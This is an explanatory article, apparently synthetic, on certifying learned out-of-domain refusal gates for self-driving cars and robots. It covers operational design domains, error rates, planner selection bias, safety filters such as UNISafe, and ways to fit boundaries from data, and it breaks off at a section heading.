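# Certifying a Learned Out-of-Domain Refusal Mechanism for Autonomous Planning Systems

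## What is a learned refusal mechanism, and what would it mean to certify one?

A learned refusal mechanism is a component of a self-driving car, an autonomous aircraft or a robot that accepts or refuses the situation the machine is in. If it accepts, the machine's planning software chooses what to do next. If it refuses, control passes to something simpler, such as a routine that brings the vehicle to a stop. Engineers often write refusal rules by hand, such as no driving in snow or outside the mapped area. For a learned mechanism, an algorithm instead fits a boundary around the situations in a set of example data, and the mechanism refuses whatever falls outside. The mechanism is often called a gate, and the boundary is called the learned boundary.

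Certifying a gate means stating how badly it can go wrong and under which assumptions that statement holds. Statisticians, mathematicians and regulators use the word "certify" to mean different things, and a gate can be certified in one sense but not in the others.

### From sensors to motion

Suppose the makers of a small delivery vehicle trained it on recordings from one dry summer. The morning after a storm, it turns onto a street flooded from kerb to kerb.

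The vehicle's cameras, laser scanner and satellite receiver produce raw readings. Software condenses them into a state estimate consisting of the vehicle's position and speed, the shape of the road, and the objects nearby. The gate reads the sensor data or the state estimate and accepts or refuses. If it accepts, the planner generates candidate plans (hold 40 km/h, slow to 15, steer towards the middle of the road, stop), scores each by its predicted outcome, and selects one to execute.

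*Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) sets out a common version of this under the name "generate-many, pick-one". A generative model samples $C$ candidate trajectories $\hat\tau^{(1)}, \dots, \hat\tau^{(C)}$, each covering the next $H$ time steps. A learned function $J$ estimates how good each would be in the long run, and the planner takes the best:

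$$\hat\tau^* \in \arg\max_{i} J(\hat\tau^{(i)})$$

The machine executes only the first action of $\hat\tau^*$. Then it takes new readings and the cycle starts again.

Many planners predict outcomes with a world model, a learned model of what actions lead to. The one in *Back on Track* (2026) maps a state and an action to the next state, $\hat{s}_{t+1} = \phi(s_t, a_t)$. Applying $\phi$ repeatedly to its own output produces an imagined trajectory, which the planner scores. The robot executes the first few actions of the best action sequence before the planner returns control.

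The vehicle's world model learned grip and braking distance on dry tarmac, but it will also produce predictions for the flooded street, and these may be nonsense. The argmax in the formula above will still choose an option, because it cannot return "none of these". The gate is therefore needed to refuse in such cases, and a refusal leads to the fallback.

The simplest fallback is to stop. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval law for driverless vehicles, calls this a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The law also lists milder responses for when a vehicle reaches the edge of its permitted conditions, such as a lower top speed or a remote operator's help. In its guidance, the University of York asks developers to show three things separately: that the vehicle is safe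 within its defined conditions, that it detects when those conditions no longer hold (the gate's function), and that it then reaches a safe state or hands over to a human driver.

### The conditions written down, the data, and what the model gets right

Detecting that "the conditions no longer hold" requires a set of conditions to check against. At least three different sets could be meant, and people switch between them without noticing.

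Engineers write the operational design domain (ODD), which the EU regulation defines as the "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function", where ADS stands for automated driving system. Typical entries are weather, place and time of day. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) splits an ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which records how the parameters constrain each other. The taxonomy can be fairly easy to write, but the ontology is often hard. For example, the depth of water a vehicle can cross depends on its speed, the road surface and the slope, and few people could write that relation down in advance.

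The training distribution is the process that produced the training data. Situations from that process are in-distribution, and the rest are out-of-distribution (OOD). The boundary between them is blurry. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened a set of test photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy on them fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. No fact determines the step at which the photographs stopped being in-distribution. The same problem arises when a road goes from damp to shiny to flooded.

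Then there is the model scope, which Guérin and colleagues define as the set of inputs on which a particular trained model $f$ is correct:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs and $\Omega$ is an oracle that returns the true answer. The definition suits classifiers. A planner rarely has one true answer, so "correct" has to mean something like "the selected plan would turn out acceptably", by a standard that must be written down. Model scope is specific to one model, so retraining the planner changes its scope even if the ODD stays the same.

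Suppose the delivery vehicle's ODD covers paved streets in one town, by day, with rain allowed and snow excluded. Any two of the sets can then differ.

The flooded street is inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. The ODD allows rain and, through an oversight, sets no limit on water depth, while the training data was collected during a dry summer.

A dry street in low evening sun can be inside the training distribution but outside the model scope, because the recordings contain many such streets and the planner still swerves at a shadow. Guérin and colleagues call these cases in-distribution errors. A model can make them even on the data it learned from, and one of their classifiers got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. The reverse also happens, when the recordings contain no damp streets but the planner handles one correctly.

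The ODD and the model scope can differ. For example, the ODD forbids driving in a dusting of snow, but the planner might handle it. The dangerous case is a condition that the ODD permits but the planner mishandles. In April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi detected flood water and drove on at reduced speed, and the company later narrowed the vehicles' approved scope of operation, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator.

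Guérin and colleagues argue that a gate should follow the model scope, because only that matters for safety, and that the training distribution is a stand-in for it. To measure how good a stand-in it is, they used 27 out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets and two classifier architectures to simulate a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every OOD image and accepts every in-distribution one. On test sets made of entirely new classes, the most favourable kind, the median share of the classifier's errors that this detector caught was still below 93%. It did worse on blurred, brightened or maliciously altered images. The exact figures depend on how many familiar images the test mixes in, but the shortfall is hard to avoid because an OOD detector accepts familiar inputs even when the classifier gets them wrong.

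They advise judging every monitor by the errors it catches. This is easy for image classifiers because labelled images are plentiful. It is much harder for planners, because nobody knows whether a plan was acceptable until the vehicle or a trustworthy simulator has carried it out. So designers often judge monitors against the ODD or the training distribution instead, because they can check those.

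Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, turn the three sets into a classification of monitors:

- ODD monitors check the written conditions, usually by fixed rules on extra sensors such as satellite positioning. Because they are rules, engineers can verify them by conventional means.
- OOD monitors compare the input with the training data, and look at nothing but the input and perhaps some metadata.
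- Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors look for signs of failure in what the model itself produces, either its internal activations or its output.

This classification differs from established usage. Dario and colleagues file many techniques published as "OOD detectors" under OMS because they read a network's internal features, so when such a detector fires, nobody can tell whether the input was strange or the model misread an ordinary one. The classification also affects where a gate can sit, because an ODD or OOD monitor can act before the planner runs, while an OMS monitor for the planner needs at least part of the planner's computation.

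Dario and colleagues depict the training distribution as lying inside the ODD, because developers are supposed to collect data that represents it. But when they checked a public training set of 12,212 runway images against the ODD for their landing system, only about 64% of the images were inside it, and they discarded the rest.

Researchers use "out-of-model-scope" in different ways. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) use it to mean that the network has failed to find enough task-relevant features in the image, such as runway edges. If a network found all of those features but still placed the runway wrongly, the input would be within scope for Valentin and colleagues but out of scope for Guérin and colleagues.

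### Two error rates

A gate of the usual kind computes a score $s(x)$ for the input $x$, high for unfamiliar situations and low for familiar ones, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. It accepts if $s(x) \le \tau$ and refuses otherwise. (Some designs, including the one by Christensen and colleagues, turn the scale upside down and accept high scores. Nothing hangs on it.)

Let $D$ be the domain, the situations that the planner may handle. For the delivery vehicle take $D$ from the training distribution, so that the flooded street counts as out-of-domain even though the ODD permits it. Let $X$ be a situation drawn at random from those the vehicle will meet. The gate can then fail in two ways, with these probabilities:

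$$\text{false refusal rate} = P(s(X) > \tau \mid X \in D)$$

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = P(s(X) \le \tau \mid X \notin D)$$

False refusals strand the vehicle on dry streets. False acceptances send it into the water.

A bound on either the false acceptance rate or the false refusal rate is evidence of skill only alongside a figure for the other, because a gate can keep one of them low without using its input. If $\tau$ is below every possible score, the gate refuses everything. Its false acceptance rate is 0, but its false refusal rate is 1 and the vehicle can never operate. A gate that ignores its sensors and refuses 1% of situations at random has a false refusal rate of 1%, but it accepts 99% of floods. For any gate that ignores its input, the two rates add up to 1.

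Both rates are conditional, which matters when reading published results. Suppose the vehicle meets 10,000 streets in a season, 20 of them flooded, and the gate accepts 5 of the 20. The false acceptance rate is 25%, but the accepted floods are only 0.05% of all streets. Even with no gate, that share would be only 0.2%. Dario and colleagues report unconditional shares like these. Their "residual hazard" is the share of all images on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts, and their "availability cost" is the share of all images that the monitor wrongly rejects. These are sensible measures of how a whole system would perform, but residual hazard can be low even with a poor gate if danger is rare in the test set.

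False refusals are much easier to measure than false acceptances. Developers can estimate the false refusal rate by running the gate on ordinary dry streets that were not used to fit it and counting the refusals. Estimating the false acceptance rate requires a representative sample of everything out-of-domain that the vehicle will ever meet, including floods, fallen cables, carnival processions and things nobody has listed. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) makes this point about learned detectors in general. Because these detectors learn from examples of one class only, their developers can measure false alarms and rank detectors on chosen datasets, but they do not get an absolute detection rate.

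The same work allows an exception for simple checks on known hazards. Suppose that half of all out-of-scope use consists of driving outside Germany, and that a position check catches 99% of it. The detection probability is then at least $0.5 \times 0.99 = 0.495$, even if the system detects nothing else. The 99% can come from tests, but the "half" is partly expert opinion, so the 0.495 bound is no more reliable than that opinion.

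### What "certified" can mean

One kind of certificate is a **bound on an error rate over a distribution**, such as a false refusal rate of at most $\varepsilon$. Christensen and colleagues set their threshold to meet such a bound, using held-out cases and a documented "false-exclusion budget". The general technique is conformal calibration, which picks the threshold from the ranks of the held-out scores. It requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint probability. Dry streets from the same summer plausibly satisfy this. Bounding false acceptances in the same way would require calibration floods that are exchangeable with future floods.

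**A proof over a stated region of inputs** shows, without using probabilities, that the gate refuses every $x$ in the region $R$. For example, $R$ might contain every image that differs from a given photograph of a flooded street by less than some amount per pixel. Christensen and colleagues prove a small version in which $R$ is a finite list of recorded out-of-domain examples. Their procedure shrinks the accepted area until every example scores below the acceptance threshold, and they prove that the shrinking terminates. Such a proof assumes that the mathematical description of the gate matches the software on the vehicle, and it is useful only if $R$ contains the images of real floods.

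**A guarantee under arbitrary change of distribution** means that the false acceptance rate stays below some $\delta$ whatever mix of situations the vehicle meets. That mix might be one flooded street repeated over and over, and on a single out-of-domain input, a deterministic gate fixed in advance has a false acceptance rate of either 0 or 1. So for any $\delta$ below 1, such a gate must refuse every out-of-domain input. Because the guarantee assumes nothing about how often situations occur, methods need information from elsewhere. They usually assume that the right answer for each situation stays fixed while the frequencies change, and that the rule behind the right answers belongs to a known, limited family. Some methods also let the gate see unlabelled data from the new surroundings before it decides what to accept.

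**A regulator's approval.** Under the European Commission's regulation, an approval authority or its technical service assesses the manufacturer's documents and tests. The resulting type-approval certificate covers the whole driving system, and the gate gets no separate certificate. The manufacturer must explain, among other things, how the design keeps operation safe when conditions exceed the ODD. It must also show that the system is free from "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations within the ODD.

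In June 2026 a UN vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must run a safety management system and support their claims with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Approving a vehicle this way relies on assumptions about people and institutions as much as about inputs. It assumes that the evidence is honest and sufficient, that the assessors can judge it, and that the vehicle on the road is still the one they assessed.

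## Why refuse before plans are scored, and is that early enough?

A planner cannot rely on poor plan scores to detect that the vehicle is somewhere it cannot handle, so it needs a separate gate before scoring. Each score is a prediction, and because the planner picks the plan with the best score, it tends to pick one whose score is better than it should be. This error grows as the predictions get worse, which they tend to do outside the training distribution (the meaning of "out-of-domain" in this section).

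### Picking the best score also picks the errors

*Search or Scoring?* (2026) writes the cost that a planner predicts for a plan $a$ as the real cost plus an error:

$$c(a) = c_{\rm real}(a) + \epsilon(a)$$

The planner executes the plan with the lowest $c(a)$. That plan may have a low real cost, or $c(a)$ may just be far below its real cost.

Suppose the planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost from 100 candidates, each with a true cost of 10. Let the prediction errors be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that each prediction is right on average. The lowest of 100 such draws is about −2.5 on average, so the chosen plan has a predicted cost of about 7.5, which is 2.5 below its true cost. If the standard deviation is 5, the chosen plan has a predicted cost of about −2.5, which is 12.5 below its true cost.

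Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Adding candidates makes it worse, but slowly. The selected candidate's average error rises from 1.5 standard deviations with 10 candidates to 3.2 with 1,000.

If one of the 100 plans is truly better, with a cost of 5, the planner picks it about 99 times in 100 when the standard deviation is 1, and about 8 times in 100 when the standard deviation is 5. Otherwise, it executes a plan that is no better than the rest.

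The planner cannot rely on a poor best score as its signal to refuse, because a good score is no evidence that the vehicle is in domain. In the earlier example of 100 equal plans, a planner that refuses whenever the lowest predicted cost is above 8 would refuse about 10% of the time on dry streets, where the standard deviation is 1. On flooded streets, where the standard deviation is 5, it would practically never refuse, because one of the 100 plans almost always has a very low predicted cost.

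The arithmetic assumes independent errors, but real errors are partly shared. *CriticJEPA* (2026) points out that an error common to all candidates leaves their ranking unchanged. Shared errors therefore reduce the selection effect, but they don't make the scores a better basis for refusal. For example, if the world model underestimates every plan's braking distance by the same amount, all of the scores look fine.

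### What happens when planners search learned models

*CriticJEPA* measured the effect at 720 replanning points in a planner that improves its plans by gradient steps. As the number of steps rose to 90, the predicted outcome kept improving while the executed outcome stalled. The gap between them, which the paper calls optimism, grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) found that when a planner used a scorer learned from preference labels, searching harder lowered the true return on every task but one. With a perfect scorer, searching harder maintained or improved the return on every task except one with a hopping robot, so most of the damage came from the learned scores. With the learned scorer, searching harder helped only on a window-opening task. Most of the states in that task were outside the labelled data even without search, so unfamiliar states do not always get misleading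 scores.

A natural safeguard is to check the model's accuracy before a planner uses it. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) tested this safeguard on board games. A language model wrote the rules of a game as a program, and a search algorithm used the program to plan moves. The program passed the check if it predicted every move correctly in a sample of randomly played games.

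One of the games resembles chess on a 5×5 board. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak under which the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches its move limit. The tiebreak decides about 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program that lacks it can pass the check with 100% accuracy, and it is still right about at least 98% of the states its own planner visits. But a hand-written program without the tiebreak won only 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the full rules, compared with 49.5% for an equally matched player. (Draws count as half a win, and there were 4,800 games in all.) The language model wrote 20 programs from the incomplete rules. Nine passed the check, and those nine won 34.5% of their games.

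If a rule comes up in a share $r$ of random games, a check of $N$ games misses it with probability $(1-r)^N$. For the tiebreak and a 40-game check, that is 36%. A 200-game check would miss it less than 1% of the time, but there may be rarer rules. Choosing the right games can help more than adding random ones. In another game, which Aguilar Martín built to expose the problem, 2,000 random games revealed no errors in a faulty program. Replacing one of them with a game played by a trusted planner was enough to reject the program. The problem did not appear in several smaller games with complete rules. But it carries over to driving, because a sample of ordinary journeys shows where human drivers went, and a planner may go elsewhere.

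Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, test instead whether the training data support the decision. Their world models predict the result of an action as a video. For a planner $\pi$ and any fixed action $b$, they compute a certificate:

$$\mathsf{Cert}_b = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat u_\pi(x) - \hat u(x,b)\big] - \hat\varepsilon\,\lVert\hat\alpha_b - \hat\alpha_\pi\rVert$$

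The first term is the model's estimate of how much better the planner does than a policy that always takes action $b$. The second term, a deduction for possible error, is the model's estimated error $\hat\varepsilon$ multiplied by a factor that is large when the comparison depends on actions that are rare in the training data. The weight $\hat\alpha$ is how often a policy takes an action divided by how often that action appears in the data. The model passes if the certificate is above a small negative tolerance for every $b$.

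In a simulated task where a robot pushes a block across a table, 22% of decisions passed a version of this test for single decisions. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the other decisions, on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1. Selecting the same share of decisions by the picture quality of the predicted videos gave an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the decisions left out.

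Kim and colleagues also varied the number of candidates, and the results fit the arithmetic above. When 5% of the training clips showed something other than the default action, raising the number of candidates from 16 to 128 cut regret from 0.45 to 0.30. When only 0.5% of the clips did, regret went from 0.75 to 0.77 with the same increase.

The certificate cannot act as a gate before scoring because it needs the model's predicted scores. It also measures how well the data cover the *actions* in scenes like the recorded ones. In a scene unlike them, such as a flooded street, the estimates of error and support would themselves be extrapolations.

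*Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* presents SAGE, a method that evaluates whether a plan is feasible separately from how good it would be. SAGE uses a second learned model to predict each of the first ten steps of a candidate plan, and measures how far the plan departs from those predictions. The average departure is the plan's energy. SAGE discards the 20% of candidates with the highest energy, then picks the remaining candidate with the highest score after subtracting a small energy penalty.

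In a maze test with 500 candidate plans, selection by score alone could pick plans that went through walls, and SAGE suppressed those plans. Over 18 standard control tasks, SAGE raised the average score from 95.6 to 97.7 and added 6.8% to the computing time. The gain on the three maze tasks was within the noise.

But SAGE always keeps 80% of the candidates. On a flooded street, it would discard the most unusual 20% and still follow one of the remaining plans. It improves the choice among plans, but a gate would still be needed to decide whether any of them should be used.

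### What a late refusal costs

A system could let the planner finish and then decide whether to trust the plan it chose. *Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026) does this while training simulated robots. In each of four rounds of refinement, its planner runs 256 candidates through a world model, four times each, for eight steps per run. That makes 4,096 imagined runs, or about 33,000 steps of the world model, all of which the system must compute even when it rejects the result. A gate in front of the planner instead computes one score for the present situation. Waiting for the planner also delays the fallback, and a vehicle at 40 km/h covers 11 metres every second, so a later fallback has less road to stop in.

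The late check's advantage is that it can test the plan itself. Tran and Yu run the winning plan four more times with fresh random noise, and do the same for the action sequence that the robot's learned policy would have chosen. They use the plan only if its average advantage is more than twice the spread of the policy's results. The new runs matter because the plan won the search partly through luck in the earlier ones.

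Tran and Yu compared planning with and without this check from 1,800 saved states. In the 1,054 states where the policy alone would have failed, planning succeeded in 44 with the check and 25 without it. In the 746 where the policy alone would have succeeded, planning failed in 13 with the check and 31 without it. The check improved both results, but its fresh runs remove only errors that come from random draws. If the world model is wrong about water, it is wrong in every run, and Tran and Yu note that their check cannot detect such shared errors.

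### A familiar street can lead to an unfamiliar one

Refusing before plans are scored avoids the selection effect, because the gate's decision does not depend on which plan scores best. But an early gate evaluates only the present situation. Suppose the delivery vehicle is waiting at a dry junction like hundreds in its training data. The gate correctly accepts the situation, but some of the candidate plans take a road out of the junction that dips into a flooded underpass.

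The selection effect then favours plans that enter the underpass. Suppose 90 plans stay on dry streets, with a prediction error of standard deviation 1, and 10 enter the underpass, with a standard deviation of 5. If all 100 have the same true cost, the planner picks one of the 10 about 97% of the time. If the underpass plans are much worse, it picks them less often, but the larger errors still raise their chance of being picked.

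*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines a check on the driving scene with a check on the planned trajectory, because each misses cases that the other can catch. In one example, a planner turning left through dense traffic plans a path that ends in a collision. A check on the scene alone would miss this failure because the planner met similar scenes in training.

They tested the combination on nuPlan, a large driving dataset, and counted the less frequent half of its scenario types as out-of-distribution. Together, the two checks flagged 90.5% of the cases classed as potentially unsafe, compared with 65.7% for a baseline that checks only the scene and 55.3% for one that checks only the trajectory's uncertainty. This supports using both, with two reservations. They class every out-of-distribution scene as potentially unsafe, whether or not the vehicle did anything wrong, so familiar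 scenes with bad plans made up only about 1% of these cases. The scene check is also weak by itself, since a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar scenes also accepts about 61% of unfamiliar ones.

### UNISafe: treating the unfamiliar as a failure to avoid

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces UNISafe, a more thorough check on where actions lead. UNISafe is a safety filter, which evaluates each action before the robot takes it and replaces any that leads towards danger. The actions can come from a planner, a learned policy or a person with a remote control.

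UNISafe uses a world model that compresses camera images into a latent state $z$ and predicts the next latent state from $z$ and an action $a$. A classifier trained on labelled recordings assigns each state a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative for known kinds of failure, such as a collapsed tower.

Seo and colleagues begin with a Dubins car, a standard vehicle model that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car must stay out of a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the training data contain no recordings of a car entering the rectangle. When the world model predicts what happens if the car drives in, the next frames show it safe somewhere else, an error Seo and colleagues call a hallucination. A filter that relies on these frames therefore treats driving into the rectangle as safe.

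UNISafe checks whether each transition, a pair of a state and an action, is familiar. Checking only the predicted states would miss the problem, because the step into the rectangle is unfamiliar but the imagined state after the jump looks ordinary.

**Measuring unfamiliarity.** Alongside the world model, UNISafe trains an ensemble of $K$ small networks (ten for the car, five for the robot arm) to predict the next latent state. They start from different random weights. They learn to agree on transitions that are common in the data and tend to disagree elsewhere. Each network outputs a normal distribution $\hat f_k$, and the uncertainty of a transition is

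$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(\hat f_k)$$

where $H$ is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the spread of the pooled predictions, and the second is the average spread of the individual ones. If a block could really fall either way and every network predicts the same broad range of outcomes, the two terms cancel and $u$ is 0. If each network confidently predicts a different outcome, $u$ is large. It therefore measures missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) separately from randomness in the world.

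**Adding it to the failures.** UNISafe counts a transition as an out-of-distribution failure if $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, which Seo and colleagues set by conformal calibration on familiar recordings. They combine these failures with the known ones in a single margin:

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the transition into it was too uncertain, so UNISafe treats excessive uncertainty as a failure.

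Checking one step ahead is not enough, because entering a forbidden zone can become unavoidable more than one step before it happens. In one of the car tests, forbidden zones begin 0.6 m to either side of the centre line. The car moves at 1 m/s and turns at up to 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 m. A car on the centre line that points straight at a forbidden zone is certain to enter it, because the car needs 0.8 m to turn away and has only 0.6 m.

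Reachability analysis finds such states. UNISafe extends the latent state with its uncertainty, $\tilde z = (z, u)$, and looks for a value function $V$ that satisfies

$$V(\tilde z) = \min\big\{\tilde\ell(\tilde z),\ \max_{a} V(\tilde z')\big\}$$

where $\tilde z'$ is the state that follows $\tilde z$ after action $a$. $V(\tilde z)$ is the worst margin that the robot will meet from now on if it always acts as safely as possible. If it is negative, the robot can no longer avoid a failure. Seo and colleagues approximate $V$ by reinforcement learning inside the world model, which also gives them a fallback policy that takes the safest action it can find. The filter switches to this policy whenever a proposed action has $u > \epsilon$ or leads to a state where $V$ is below a small safety margin.

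**Results.** The baseline is a filter of the same design that knows only the labelled failures.

| Test | Labelled failures only | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| Car: unsafe states judged safe | 30% | 5% |
| Car: 181 difficult starts that stayed safe | 63% | 82% |
| Simulated arm: failures in 1,000 trials | 30% | 20% |
| Real arm: tower collapses in 50 replays | 82% | 8% |

The car had to avoid a circular obstacle, and the training data consisted of 1,000 expert runs that stayed clear of danger and 50 random ones. The improvement is limited to difficult cases. Across all of the roughly 10,000 starts from which the car could stay safe, the baseline kept it safe 98% of the time and UNISafe 97%. The improvement also depends on missing data. With no random runs, UNISafe classified states with 84% balanced accuracy and the baseline with 50%, which is no better than guessing. With 500 random runs, both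 reached 97%. UNISafe's results in the car tests also benefited from the car's true position, which Seo and colleagues used to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the map, where driving was safe but unfamiliar.

No recording in the forbidden-zone test entered the zones, so every failure was unfamiliar. UNISafe judged 5% of unsafe states to be safe, compared with 44% for a version that checked only how familiar the latent states were and ignored the actions. This supports checking transitions.

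The simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. Without a filter, it failed in 41% of trials. UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it replaced 38% of the arm's actions, and 8% of the trials ran out of time.

The real arm played Jenga, where a player removes a block from a tower without toppling it. Seo and colleagues trained the filter on 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. They then replayed 50 action sequences that had each toppled the tower. With UNISafe running, the tower fell in about four of the 50. This is the most impressive result, although it comes from one task, one arrangement of blocks and few trials.

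Seo and colleagues' statistical bound covers only how often the filter misclassifies a familiar transition as unfamiliar, and they do not claim a guarantee for the whole system. The world model can still mispredict a familiar transition, and because the ensemble is separate from the world model, it may assign low uncertainty where the world model is wrong.

Errors in long plans are also harder to detect. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied ensemble disagreement in the same type of world model. The disagreement reflected the error of single steps but not the error that builds up over a long imagined run. Such runs tended to drift back towards well-recorded regions of the latent space, where the networks agree, so the measured uncertainty fell while the real error grew. UNISafe may catch the step at which a run leaves those regions, but a run that drifts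 away gradually may have no such step.

UNISafe also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state. If it doesn't, Seo and colleagues warn, the filter may act unpredictably or make things worse. They therefore have the robot halt and ask for human help if the fallback policy's own action has $u > \epsilon$. In the Jenga task, the arm kept working when the target block changed colour, but halted when the whole image looked very different. By then the system had already processed an image that its encoder was never trained on. An early gate would refuse such an image at the start, so a system needs both an early gate and something like UNISafe.

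### Which checks go where

Some conditions are the same for every candidate plan, such as whether the camera is working, whether it is snowing, and whether the street looks like those in the training data. A gate should check these before the planner starts. This saves computation and leaves only one chance to miss a bad situation. Suppose all 100 candidate plans on a flooded street are dangerous, and a check on individual plans misses 5% of dangerous plans, independently. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or over 99%, and the planner will then execute a plan that passed. Real misses are correlated, which lowers the figure, but a check that works well on single plans can still be poor protection when a planner generates hundreds.

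The system must check where each candidate plan leads. This means checking whether the plan's transitions are predictable, whether the training data contain enough similar actions in similar scenes, and whether the fallback would still work from the states the plan passes through. The plan through the underpass fails at least the first check, and no check on the dry junction could have revealed that.

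The checks on individual plans should be pass or fail, and should come before the planner compares scores. If the planner instead subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score, a sufficiently overrated plan can still win. Seo and colleagues used an uncertainty penalty to train the arm's policy in the block-pulling task. The policy failed in 63% of trials, and in 95% when they varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks. Adding the UNISafe filter to the same policy cut these figures to 26% and 36%. If no plan passes, the system should treat that as a refusal and hand over to the fallback.

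Both kinds of check must run in every planning cycle. New camera images replace imagined states with observed ones, which limits the drift that Berger and colleagues found. But checking the underpass again helps only if the vehicle still has room to stop.

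## How is a boundary on acceptable inputs learned from data?

Engineers fit the boundary to records of acceptable situations. Each record is a point in a space with one axis per parameter, such as speed or water depth. The fitting method determines how much of the space around and between these points the refusal mechanism accepts. Here, "out-of-domain" means outside the operational design domain (ODD), and the records are only a sample of that domain.

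### Ranges and hulls

The simplest boundary is a range for each parameter, but this doesn't capture how parameters constrain each other. Suppose the delivery vehicle has driven through 20 cm of water at 5 km/h and on dry streets at 50 km/h. The gate then accepts 20 cm of water at 50 km/h, because the depth and the speed are each within their recorded range.

The convex hull is tighter. It is the smallest convex shape that contains every point, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. It would refuse 20 cm at 50 km/h, but it accepts everything between the records, including regions that contain no records. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of points on a circle, whose hull includes the empty middle.

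Christensen and colleagues tested hulls on domains with known shapes, using 1,000 points from each. One domain was two separate discs, and about half of the hull around them was empty space. Another was a ring with an outer radius of 4 and an inner radius of 1. The hull accepted the entire hole, but its false acceptance rate was only 0.9% because the hole made up that share of the sampled out-of-domain area. Their own method had a higher rate, 1.6%, but its errors were closer to the ring's edges. A false acceptance rate therefore depends heavily on where the test points are.

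Empty regions inside a hull matter more when an optimiser is searching for inputs with good predicted values. In *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) trained small neural networks to imitate a known function on eight two-dimensional data sets. They then used an optimiser to search the hull for the input with the lowest predicted value. On a banana-shaped data set, the search ended at a point away from the data, where the network predicted −5.2 and the true value was about 3.3. With a boundary that followed the shape of the data, the error fell from 8.52 to 0.11. On two separate clusters it fell from 3.65 to 0.01, but on three of the eight shapes the choice of boundary made almost no difference. A planner that checked its predicted states against a hull would run the same kind of search.

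Schweidtmann and colleagues also tried to determine when a hull is good enough. Their test grows a ball around each point and checks for holes and gaps that persist as the balls get bigger. It detects rings and separate clusters, but it could not distinguish the banana from an oval. Their procedure uses a hull whenever the test finds no holes or clusters, so it would have used one for the banana, where the hull did worst.

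### Distance, density and the one-class SVM

A gate can instead accept a situation if the nearest record, or the $k$-th nearest, is close enough. The accepted region can then follow rings and clusters, but someone has to choose a measure of distance, which includes deciding how many km/h count as much as a centimetre of water. If only the nearest record counts, the gate also accepts as large a region around a single outlier as around a record in a dense cluster.

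Density estimates take the number of nearby records into account. Kernel density estimation puts a small bump $K_h$ of width $h$ on each of the $N$ records and averages them:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_h(x - x_i)$$

The gate accepts $x$ if the estimated density $\hat p(x)$ is above a cutoff. In tests on predicting material properties, Schultz and colleagues found that low density generally went with large prediction errors and unreliable uncertainty estimates. The review *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes a similar link between errors and a density computed from nearest neighbours. So in these fields, closeness to the training data is a useful proxy for model scope.

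But density measures how common a condition is, and a rare condition can be harmless. Because a density must integrate to 1, another month of recordings from the town centre would also lower the estimated density for the outskirts, even though nothing there had changed.

The one-class support vector machine (SVM) fits a boundary without estimating the density everywhere. It accepts $x$ if

$$\sum_i w_i K(x_i, x) \ge \rho$$

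where $K$ is again a bump around each record. Training sets most of the weights $w_i$ to zero, so that only records on or outside the boundary count, and a setting called $\nu$ caps the share of training records left outside.

If the bumps are too wide, the accepted region covers holes in the data, and if they are too narrow, it breaks into separate pieces. This method followed the banana-shaped data set well for Schweidtmann and colleagues, but when Christensen and colleagues tuned the method automatically on a different banana-shaped data set, it did hardly better than the hull. The records contain only acceptable situations, so a tuning rule cannot count false acceptances.

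### The kernel-based ODD

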